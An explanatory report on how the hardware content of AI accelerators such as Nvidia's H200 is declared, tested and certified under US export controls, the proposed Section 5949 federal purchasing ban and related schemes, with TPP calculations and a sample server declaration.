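# Certifying the Hardware Content of AI Accelerators: Declarations, Supplier Checks and Registries

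## What is inside an AI accelerator and who supplies it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's competing MI325X are examples. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the more powerful accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has revised that requirement many times, most recently on 19 November 2026. US procurement officials have also proposed rules to keep certain Chinese semiconductors out of federal purchases.

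Rules like these depend on facts about hardware content, meaning the parts and functions that a chip or server contains. A company can put such facts in a declaration, a signed statement about its own product. Certification goes further because the maker or an outside body formally finds that the product meets stated requirements. Both require knowing the facts, but knowledge about an accelerator is scattered because no single company makes one from start to finish.

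### The parts of an H200

The logic die at the centre of Nvidia's H200 is a rectangle of silicon carrying about 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. It measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Transistor count is only a rough guide to speed, because designers can divide transistors differently between calculation, memory within the die and links to other chips.

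Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into "nodes" with names such as 5 nanometres. The names label generations and no longer measure anything on the chip. At the advanced nodes, transistors are "non-planar", meaning that the channel carrying the current stands up from the silicon surface and the gate that switches it wraps around the channel. According to Holland & Knight's (2024) summary of the US legal definition, a logic chip counts as "advanced-node" if it has non-planar transistors or comes from a node of 16/14 nanometres or less.

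A fast logic die sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks millimetres from the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. The H200 has six stacks, which together move 4,800 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security put certain HBM under export control in its own right in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), on the ground that advanced AI models need its capacity and bandwidth.

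Packaging joins these pieces. The logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring, which sits on a larger base with the contacts for a circuit board. Buyers handle this whole package as "the chip". Some newer accelerators hold two or more logic dies in one package, so a product's performance can be a multiple of a single die's. Accelerators also need links to one another, because training a large model takes thousands of them and they must constantly exchange results. Each H200 can exchange data with other accelerators in the same server at up to 900 gigabytes per second.

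### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs the H200 but owns no factory that could make it. It knows the accelerator's performance better than anyone because it decided how many calculating units to include and how fast they run. It knows less about who has the accelerators once they ship. The Washington think tank CNAS observed in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that neither exporters nor US Commerce Department officials could reliably tell who held AI chips after export.

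The design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, called a "front-end fabricator" in US rules. For the H200, the foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. A foundry knows the manufacturing process but may not know how the chip will perform. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained, in a rule written partly to help foundries comply, that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The agency therefore preferred to base controls on two cruder facts that a foundry can verify: the process node, which it can verify immediately, and the transistor count, which it can verify by talking to the company that packages the chip.

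The memory comes from different suppliers. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each can state the bandwidth and dimensions of its own stacks precisely, but has to learn from its customer which processor a stack will sit beside.

The packager, or OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), comes next. TSMC does this work itself for the H200, but many chip designers hire a separate firm. The packager can count the logic dies and memory stacks and measure their area, but it cannot tell by inspection how many multiplications a die performs each second. BIS described how customers could exploit the split between foundry and packager. Since October 2023 its guidance had treated a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges the exporter to investigate before shipping. A customer could order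 a die just under that count from a foundry, then have another company package it into a product above the control threshold. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that advanced logic chips are controlled accelerators unless the companies involved can rebut the presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how the November 2026 rule reduced the ways of doing so.

Next in the chain, board and server makers buy finished packages, often eight to a board, and add central processors, network cards, power supplies, storage and a small management computer with its own firmware. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro relies on the part number and datasheet to know what the accelerator contains, since opening the package would destroy it. It knows more than anyone else in the chain about the rest of the server, but it tends to know less about suppliers beyond those it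 buys from directly. It also has a legal reason to care what the package contains. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign-made chip subject to US export controls remains under those controls after it is built into a foreign-made board or server.

A reseller may never open the box. It has model names, serial numbers and invoices, and it knows the buyer, or at least the name the buyer gave. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. The scheme could have worked even if every recorded fact about the chips' hardware content was correct.

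Only the data centre regularly runs the finished machine. Its engineers can read the identity that each accelerator reports, check the firmware version and time a standard calculation. These checks would not reveal which company made a voltage regulator on the board.

### Performance, origin and security functions

Three kinds of hardware content matter to the controls, and each calls for different evidence.

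The most familiar property of an accelerator is its performance, meaning how much arithmetic it can do or how fast its memory is. An H200's designer can calculate its computing power, and a laboratory can roughly confirm the figure by running the chip.

Origin means who made each part. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the proposed federal purchasing ban applies to components within products, so a single small chip from a named Chinese manufacturer could bar a whole server from federal purchase. Performance tests cannot show who made a part, so someone has to trace it through purchase records or identify it physically.

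Security functions let a chip protect itself or prove something about itself. CNAS reported that leading firms already sold chips with many of the features needed, including checks that only approved software loads and ways for an outsider to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chip. It also recommended location verification, in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip whose reply returns within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Certifying such a function involves checking that it resists tampering as well as that it exists, because a smuggler can be a well-resourced attacker with the hardware in hand. CNAS cautioned that makers of commercial chips do not typically design these mechanisms to withstand such an attacker.

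A product can do well on one of these and badly on another. A server might contain eight H200s and, on its power board, a controller chip from a manufacturer on the proposed federal exclusion list. It would need a licence for China because its accelerators are far above the export threshold, and the controller would be a problem for a sale to a US agency. The controller would still be a problem if the accelerators were too slow for any export control. Replacing it might satisfy the purchasing rule, but the accelerators might still have no means of proving where they are.

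### Measuring performance

US export rules express computing power as total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is included because the industry customarily counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the trillions of operations per second listed on a manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Multiplying by it accounts for the extra work of arithmetic on longer numbers.

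For an H200 working on 16-bit numbers the peak is about 989.5 trillion operations per second, or 494.75 MacTOPS:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The H200 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. With 64-bit numbers it does only about 34 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 2,176. The rule uses the highest value. The H200 has the same logic die and TPP as Nvidia's earlier H100, but better memory.

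Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, but that figure is for sparse arithmetic, which skips multiplications by zero. The rule counts dense arithmetic, which includes them, so using the datasheet figure in the formula gives 31,664, double the correct answer.

Performance density relates this power to the silicon that produces it:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

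The applicable area is that of the logic dies with non-planar transistors. For the H200 the sum is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

BIS adopted performance density as a measure in October 2023, after its 2022 control proved easy to design around. That control combined processing power with the speed of links between chips, and Nvidia responded with versions for China that kept the processing power but had slower links. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the switch from link speed to performance density. The density limit also prevents companies from buying many small, efficient chips, each below the limit on total processing power, and wiring them together.

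The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reorganized 3A090, the export control entry for AI accelerator chips, into two paragraphs. The agency added a third, for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in December 2024.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| .a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with performance density of 5.92 or more |
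| .b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
| .c | HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |

The entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. Laboratory measurements cannot settle whether a chip qualifies for this exclusion, because that depends partly on what its maker intended and how it marketed the chip.

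The H200 exceeds the 4,800 limit more than three times over. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, shows how finely a company can cut it. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 on a die of the same size, for a density of 2.9. It slips under the 2,400 line in one half of paragraph .b and under the 3.2 line in the other. (In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway, so falling outside the thresholds does not guarantee free export.)

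The same arithmetic shows why the red flag of 50 billion transistors was a weak guide. The H200 delivers roughly 200 TPP per billion transistors, and at that rate a chip reaches the 4,800 TPP threshold with about 24 billion. BIS also judged in its January 2025 rule that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the threshold.

The measure for HBM is a stack's bandwidth divided by its footprint. Each of the H200's six stacks moves about 800 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 to 120 square millimetres, so its density is about 7, against a limit of 2. Paragraph .c applies to memory as a separate product. Once a packager joins the memory to a processor, the package counts as a processor, and TPP and performance density determine whether it is controlled.

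The November 2026 rule appears to have left these limits unchanged. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) announces new controls on data centres and on five more countries, stricter treatment of foundries and packagers, and the repeal of an earlier licensing scheme. It doesn't mention new performance thresholds, and neither does the National Law Review's account of the individual amendments. An exporter would still want to read the amended entry before classifying a product.

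Under the rule, sellers now need a licence to send accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that HBM sold separately is exempt. In licence instructions current in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security told applicants to sum the TPP of every chip in an item. A server with eight H200s therefore has a TPP of 126,656, and 95 such servers exceed the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s; the exact number is 758.

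Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has been willing to consider licences for China and Macau case by case for accelerators with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It names the H200 as an example. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but its TPP would exceed the limit if it were calculated from the sparse figure in the datasheet.

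### A product type and a single unit

These calculations describe the H200 as a product type. TPP is a theoretical peak that follows from the design, so every H200 has the same TPP, even one that overheats or no longer works. A certificate for the type is based on the designer's data and perhaps on tests of a few samples. It covers other units only to the extent that the factory keeps making the same product.

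Checking a single unit means establishing that the chip with a given serial number matches its label. Its appearance may not help much. Nvidia brought the H20 below the thresholds by disabling or limiting circuits without shrinking the die, so the die measures 814 square millimetres, the same as an H200's. An inspector would have to run the chip or get a cryptographic attestation from it, which is a signed message that proves a device's identity and firmware.

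A type certificate works well for performance but poorly for component origin, because manufacturers often buy the same component from several suppliers. Two servers with the same model number can contain power chips from different companies, so a certificate of origin for the type would have to name every permitted supplier or apply only to a particular production batch. Type certificates are partly suited to security functions, because the design determines which functions exist but the firmware on each unit determines whether they currently work.

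US export rules use both ideas without always separating them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires independent testing in the United States to verify the performance of accelerators that may now go to China. A test on one H200 would confirm the specification, but it would be weak evidence about the other units in a shipment of a thousand unless the laboratory picked its samples at random and somebody kept the crates sealed afterwards. The monthly reports that the November 2026 rule requires for some sales in the five newly controlled countries identify products only by type. The National Law Review lists the required details as product name, stock number, TPP, quantity, date and the parties, with no serial numbers. BIS can use these reports to work out how much computing power went to a customer in Malaysia, but not to show that an H200 seized in Shenzhen was part of the delivery.

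## Declarations of hardware content

A government that wants to know what a server contains usually starts by asking the seller for a declaration of its contents. How far anyone can trust the declaration depends on who signs it, which product it covers, how much the signer claims to know, what evidence the signer holds and what consequences the signer faces if it is false.

### The parts of a declaration

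If a server maker declares that one of its models contains no chips from SMIC, China's largest foundry, the declaration should be signed by somebody the government can punish, which in practice means a company within reach of its courts. The declaration should also identify the product by production batch or serial number, because servers of one model can contain parts from different suppliers.

The signer's lawyers care most about how a declaration describes the signer's knowledge. "This server contains no SMIC chips" is a guarantee, and the signer carries the risk of being wrong. If the declaration adds "to our knowledge", a company that has never checked can truthfully sign it. Many rules use wording in between, such as "after reasonable inquiry", which requires the signer to check but does not hold it responsible for chips the inquiry missed. The evidence may be purchase records, letters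 from suppliers or laboratory reports. Some rules require the signer to submit it, while others only require the signer to keep it in case an official asks.

The penalty for a false declaration often comes from a general law rather than from the rule that requires the declaration. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a fixed sum for each claim. The Act's definition of "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Anyone who wilfully misleads BIS in an export matter can face up to 20 years in prison. An honest mistake generally leads to neither penalty, so a declaration that rests on the signer's knowledge can be wrong without anyone having broken the law.

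A maker's declaration is cheap and quick, and the maker knows more than any outsider about matters such as performance. However, it could lose a sale by giving an unfavorable answer. For facts it cannot see, such as which foundry made a part it bought, the maker needs declarations from its suppliers, who may need them from their own suppliers. An outside laboratory has no sale at stake, although the seller usually pays its fee. Its certificate covers only what it measured on the units it received. A laboratory can measure how fast an H200 does arithmetic in an afternoon, but to find out who made a voltage regulator, it may have to dissolve the casing and compare the silicon with known examples, which destroys the part.

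Three US schemes use these documents in different combinations. A proposed purchasing rule relies on supplier declarations, a car-import rule relies on an annual declaration by the importer or manufacturer, and the export rule for H200-class chips uses a laboratory as well as declarations.

### The proposed federal ban on certain Chinese chips

Starting on 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies. They are SMIC; ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the working memory in computers; and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes the flash memory in storage drives. The ban also covers their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add other firms with ties to the governments of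 China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other country that Commerce designates.

The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, has to turn this law into contract terms. Congress set a deadline of 23 December 2025 for the final rule, according to Mondaq's *'(Don't) Let The Chips Fall Where They May'* (2024). The council missed that deadline and published its proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), on 17 February 2026, with comments due by 20 April. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, about a year before the ban starts.

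Part A of the proposal bars agencies from buying products that include a chip from a listed company. For critical systems, mainly those for intelligence and military use, Part B extends the ban to products that use other products containing such chips. The council's example is a ground station that controls a drone with a listed chip inside. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* (2026) points out that Part B is much narrower than Section 889, an earlier ban on Huawei and other Chinese telecoms equipment, which stops agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment anywhere in their business. Under Section 5949, a contractor could keep SMIC chips in its own office computers.

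A company that wants to sell a server to an agency would first have to make a "reasonable inquiry". The council defines this as an inquiry "intended to uncover any information in the entity's possession", including information from outside sources. The company may search supplier websites and government lists. If it still doesn't know who made the chips, it must require its immediate suppliers to inquire and certify the result. The council does not require independent audits at any level.

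The company then certifies that it has inquired and will not supply listed chips, apart from any that it discloses. Submitting the bid counts as making the certification, so the company signs nothing extra. The certification is in substance a declaration, because nobody outside the company checks it before the agency awards the contract.

A wrong declaration could pass through the supply chain unnoticed. Suppose a small firm designs a power controller and has SMIC make it. The firm sells the chip under its own brand to a distributor, which sells it to a maker of power modules, which sells the modules to a server maker, and a reseller offers the finished server to an agency. The chip's markings may therefore not show that SMIC made it. Each company asks its supplier about the chip's origin, down to the designer. If the designer gives a wrong answer, the other four companies pass it on in good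 faith. The proposal protects all four, since each may rely on its supplier's certification unless it finds a discrepancy or has reason to doubt it.

One clause is aimed at the chip designer, which knows what its products contain. A contractor or subcontractor that designs chips with US technology and buys from SMIC would have to tell its non-federal customers, as well as the government, when a product contains a listed chip. If it fails to report such a chip to the government, it must pay for any rework. The clause binds a designer only if every company between it and the agency has copied the contract terms into its own purchase orders. The council requires this, but a distributor selling standard parts from stock may not know that a chip will end up in a federal contract.

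If a bidder finds a listed chip, it must disclose what it knows about the product, the companies and facilities that designed, made, packaged and tested the chip, what the chip does and whether a compliant alternative exists. After the award, a contractor that learns of a listed chip, or has reason to suspect one, has 72 hours to report it in writing. The law would have allowed up to 60 days, the limit in the council's 2024 draft terms. Prompt reporting protects a contractor from civil liability, but a company that built the product itself must also show a "comprehensive and documentable effort" to find and remove such chips.

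The 72-hour limit gets information to the government quickly, but it may also discourage contractors from checking more thoroughly than the rule requires, because those that do will have more suspicions to report than those that file their suppliers' letters unread. The safe harbour reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a contractor can still lose a sale by reporting.

The government would bear some of the expense, but most of the estimated $530 million in the first year would fall on companies. These are the main items in the council's $489 million estimate for them:

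| Task in the first year | Companies | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | 550,000 | $352 | $193.6 million |
| Inquiry by companies that contract directly with agencies | 45,900 | $1,118 | $51.3 million |
| Inquiry by their suppliers | 229,500 | $380 | $87.2 million |
| Replacing products that companies resell or use | 2,295 | $50,000 | $114.8 million |
| Redesigning products that companies make | 115 | $325,000 | $37.4 million |

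The council's paperwork estimate works out to 12 hours a year for each direct contractor and four for each supplier. Four hours may be enough for a company that sells one kind of cable, but 12 seems too few for the maker of an AI server with hundreds of chips from dozens of suppliers. The council concedes that the effort "may vary substantially".

The estimate for replacements is less reliable. The council assumes that 5 percent of the companies making inquiries, including both direct contractors and suppliers, will find listed chips. It puts the number at 2,295, but that is 5 percent of the direct contractors alone. Five percent of both groups would be 13,770 companies, and at $50,000 each the replacements would cost about $689 million instead of $115 million. The council admits that it has "limited visibility" into how many products will need changes, so the true cost could be far from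 either figure. It estimates that annual costs would fall to about $150 million after the first year and total $1.86 billion over ten years.

Eighteen respondents commented on the 2024 advance notice, including the Coalition for Government Procurement (2024), an association of firms that sell commercial products to agencies. According to the council's summary, some respondents opposed the plan because listed parts can enter a product at almost every phase of manufacturing. Others wanted lower compliance costs and protection for proprietary information, and some wanted contracting officers to decide case by case when to apply the ban. In response, the council proposed to exempt, until 23 December 2028, commercial products that have no alternative source. It declined to exempt small purchases, reasoning that agencies buy many critical electronics that way.

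### Annual declarations for connected vehicles

BIS already runs a declaration scheme for connected vehicles. Its January 2025 rule covers passenger vehicles that communicate by radio with the outside world, as nearly all new ones now do. From model year 2027, it bars the import and sale of vehicles whose communication or automated-driving software comes from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. From model year 2030, it also bars imports of communication hardware, such as cellular modems, from those companies.

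A carmaker or hardware importer files a "declaration of conformity" with BIS at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. The declaration identifies the company and the vehicles or hardware, and certifies that the company is not knowingly dealing in banned items. The company must also have carried out due diligence and must keep its records for ten years in case BIS asks for them. "Knowingly" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company cannot keep its declaration true by choosing not to check.

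If a material change makes the declaration inaccurate, the company must file a corrected one within 60 days. If nothing has changed by the next model year, it can confirm the earlier declaration instead of filing a new one. The Section 5949 proposal has no such schedule. It would require a new certification with each bid, and the 72-hour reporting duty would cover changes between bids.

Annual declarations suit cars better than servers because carmakers plan changes around model years. A server maker may switch to another brand of power chip mid-production when its usual supplier runs out, and firmware updates can arrive in any month. An annual declaration for servers would need a definition of "material change" that includes a new chip supplier but excludes minor changes such as a new screw. Updating declarations frequently also costs money.

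Origin is harder to check under the car rule in one respect. A car importer has to find out who controls its supplier, which might be a German company with a Chinese majority owner, whereas a Section 5949 contractor checks names against a list. BIS originally proposed that every declaration include a bill of materials, but after industry objections it dropped that requirement and instead required due diligence and records kept on file. Carmakers began selling model year 2027 vehicles only in 2026, so BIS has had little time to discover how many declarations are wrong.

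### Laboratory tests before H200 exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets the conditions for case-by-case licences to export H200-class chips to China and Macau. To qualify, an exporter must make nine certifications, only two of which directly concern hardware content.

The exporter makes two declarations. In the first, it states the chip's total processing performance (TPP), total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity inside the package and peak power consumption, and it must explain any change in these figures since the chip model's launch. In the second, it confirms that an independent laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

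The remaining seven concern supply and customers. The exporter certifies that the sales will not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from US users, and that the chips are not for military or other prohibited uses. It also certifies that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped for use in the United States. It supplies the customer's screening procedures and physical security arrangements, a list of remote users from China and seven other countries, and assurances from any customer that rents out computing power.

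Nvidia can know its own stocks and sales first-hand, but for the customer's conduct it has to pass on what the customer tells it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes verifying intended use inside China as "structurally very difficult". Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, told Reuters that the government would struggle to enforce the customer checks (*US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*). The laboratory test is meant to verify the part of the application that a person in the United States can check by testing the chip itself.

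The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It must have the expertise to do the work. It cannot have an owner from China, Macau or certain other countries, or hold a stake in any party to the sale. BIS did not require any particular accreditation. It can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter must then find another before using the case-by-case policy again.

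The rule requires the laboratory to confirm TPP, total memory bandwidth, memory capacity inside the package and interconnect bandwidth. For the H200, the memory capacity is 141 gigabytes and the interconnect bandwidth is about 1,028 gigabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth is the sum of every outside connection in both directions, so it includes the 128 gigabytes per second of the link to the rest of the server as well as the links to other accelerators.

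Peak power consumption, which the exporter also has to declare, is missing from the laboratory's list.

The laboratory has to confirm that each figure is "at or below" the one in the application. Speed tests are badly suited to this because a chip running a benchmark never quite reaches its theoretical peak, so the result shows only that the chip can do at least that much. To confirm that it can do no more, the laboratory must establish that the chip is an H200 and then rely on Nvidia's design data. There is some room for error with the H200, since its TPP would have to be a third higher to reach the rule's ceiling of 21,000. The laboratory's job would be much harder with a chip just under the ceiling.

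BIS did not set the number of units to test, so the laboratory may choose its own "representative sampling". The chance of detecting a problem depends on how many chips are wrong. If the whole shipment were the wrong model, testing a single chip would reveal it. If 10 chips in a shipment of 1,000 were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have only about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them. The laboratory would need to test about 260 chips to have a 95 percent chance.

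The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that testing would verify the product's "performance and security". The regulation names only performance figures, though it also refers more broadly to "technical capabilities and functions". A cautious laboratory might read that phrase as including security functions, but a laboratory that did not test them would seem to comply.

Very few chips went through the process in its first half-year. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that Beijing had not yet formally approved the imports.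 In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but the number was "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company reportedly has a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for users in China or Macau and keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, so it isn't clear how the chips kept outside the mainland fit the rule. Nvidia still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its outlook for the quarter that ended in October.

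Testing in the United States was itself a difficulty for Beijing. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must detour through the United States to be tested. The US government's 25 percent cut of the revenue also requires this detour, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, which adds that Chinese officials worried about tampering while the chips were there. A certificate from a US laboratory does not reassure a buyer who suspects the US government, and the rule provides no way for the buyer to send an observer.

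BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the nine certifications, but reporting on the agency gives reason to doubt how thoroughly it can. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, citing Bloomberg, described heavy losses of licensing staff and approvals that took months while Kessler personally examined nearly every application. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The two accounts may describe different periods, but neither suggests that staff had ample time to check an exporter's paperwork. Neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have published a test result or named a laboratory, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the exported chips were tested.

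### Hardware bills of materials

A bill of materials, a structured list of a product's parts and their suppliers, would support a declaration with more evidence. Factories have long used these lists to order components. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a version that the maker prepares for customers or regulators.

In September 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a voluntary HBOM framework written by a joint task force of government and industry. The framework provides a common format, so that buyers can read lists from different vendors in the same way, and a dictionary of data fields such as the manufacturer and the part's origin. It also groups the reasons for wanting an HBOM into compliance, security and availability, and suggests fields for each. For example, a buyer checking compliance with a ban on certain suppliers needs the name of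 each chip's manufacturer, while a buyer worried about shortages wants to know which parts come from only one factory.

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) shows whether a server contains chips made by SMIC only if it is detailed enough to name each chip's foundry. The top level for an AI server lists the accelerators, processors, memory modules, drives and boards. The next level down for a power board lists its chips by brand and part number. The foundry that made each chip appears one level lower. A server maker can compile the first two levels from its own records and those of its direct suppliers. The third requires an answer from every chip designer, and a designer may regard its choice of foundry as a trade secret.

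An HBOM for a product model can list every part that engineers approved for a position on a board, but only a record from the production line shows which part the factory fitted in a particular server.

The FAR Council considered requiring HBOMs under Section 5949 but decided against it for now, citing the electronics industry's limited use of them and the likely cost. It argued that the inquiry and the certification would control the risk well enough, partly because the consequences of a false certification deter cheating. Deterrence does less to prevent honest mistakes. An HBOM mainly helps with those, because it lets someone else look for a part that the signer missed. The council left open the possibility of requiring HBOMs in a later rule if the industry adopts them more widely.

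### A sample declaration for an AI server

The maker of a server with eight H200s might sign the sample declaration below. Its entries draw on the disclosure fields in the Section 5949 proposal and the performance figures in the H200 rule. The last column marks what the maker can know first-hand.

| Entry | What the server maker declares | First-hand knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Company, address, responsible officer | Yes |
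| Product | Model, configuration, serial numbers of the servers covered | Yes |
| Accelerators | Eight Nvidia H200s, with the part and serial number of each | Yes, from labels and the identity each chip reports |
| Computing power | TPP of 15,832 per accelerator, 126,656 in total | No. Nvidia supplies the figure, though the maker can test speed roughly |
| Accelerator manufacture | TSMC made and packaged the logic dies | No. Nvidia's declaration |
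| High-bandwidth memory | Six stacks per accelerator, with the maker of each stack | No. Nvidia's declaration |
| Processors and network chips | Brand, part number, foundry | Brand yes, foundry no |
| Memory modules and drives | Brand, part number, maker of the memory chips inside | Brand yes, chip maker sometimes, from markings |
| Power and control chips | Brand, part number, approved substitutes, foundry | Brand yes if the maker builds the board, foundry no |
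| Management firmware | Version and digital fingerprint when the server left the factory | Yes, but not for the origin of bought-in code |
| Security functions | Software checks switched on; each accelerator gave a valid cryptographic attestation | Yes, that they worked in the factory. No, as to resistance to tampering |
| Listed suppliers | After reasonable inquiry, no chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC | No. It combines many suppliers' declarations |
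| Basis and gaps | Date of each supplier's declaration; parts for which no supplier answered | Yes |

The server maker knows which components it assembled, but it mostly repeats what others have told it about the facts that trigger the controls, namely TPP and the identity of the chipmakers. This hardly matters for TPP, because Nvidia has published the specifications and thousands of customers run the chips, but no comparable group checks the origin of a small power controller.

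The three listed companies would appear in different rows. CXMT and YMTC make memory, so their chips are most likely to be in the memory modules and storage drives, where a technician can sometimes identify them with a magnifying glass. SMIC makes chips that other companies sell under their own names, often the cheap power and control chips that a server contains in large numbers. A careful signer would therefore focus most of its inquiry on the machine's least expensive parts.

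The last entry, a list of unanswered questions, is the most unusual. It would show an agency where to look and let an honest signer avoid certifying more than it knows. Under the Section 5949 proposal, bidders give details only where they have found or suspect a listed chip, so if a supplier didn't answer questions about 40 obscure parts, the bid would not show it.

### The Energy Star test

Energy Star is the label that the US Environmental Protection Agency and Department of Energy give to energy-efficient products. Until 2010, manufacturers mostly reported their own efficiency figures, and the agencies listed the products on a public website. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested how easily a dishonest applicant could get past this system of paper declarations. It described the test in a March 2010 report, *Covert Testing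 Shows the Energy Star Program Certification Process Is Vulnerable to Fraud and Abuse*.

The investigators invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products to Energy Star in their names. The programme approved 15, rejected two and never answered on the other three. One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock, described as the size of a small generator. Another was a room air cleaner whose photograph showed an electric heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper attached. Real companies found two of the invented firms on Energy Star's list of partners and contacted them to buy products.

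Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. The check worked for two of them because the programme chose the firm that had to do the verification. For a third, the investigators got round the requirement by self-certifying that the product met an ozone safety standard, and nobody followed up.

The test shows that a false statement could get an official listing with little checking. It doesn't show how often real manufacturers cheated, since GAO wrote all the false statements itself and did not test products already on sale. Officials responded that tests of products on the market and monitoring by competitors kept manufacturers honest. Federal contractors and chip exporters also have more to lose than an invented firm with no assets, and an agency is more likely to have dealt with Nvidia or Dell before. An unknown reseller offering a small batch of servers is more like GAO's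 invented companies.

One part of the Section 5949 proposal closely resembles the old Energy Star program. The Commerce Department is considering a website naming organizations that have certified their products contain no listed chips. Buyers could rely on the site without further inquiry unless they had reason for doubt. If Commerce accepted entries without checking them, a false declaration would gain credibility from appearing on a government website, much as GAO's invented firms did under Energy Star.

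The Energy Star agencies changed their process within weeks. From April 2010, manufacturers had to submit laboratory reports, and staff reviewed each application before approving it. From January 2011, an accredited laboratory had to test each product and an independent certification body had to approve it. Manufacturers could still use their own laboratories if a certification body supervised the testing. Certification bodies also had to retest about 10 percent of the approved models every year, choosing roughly half of these at random.

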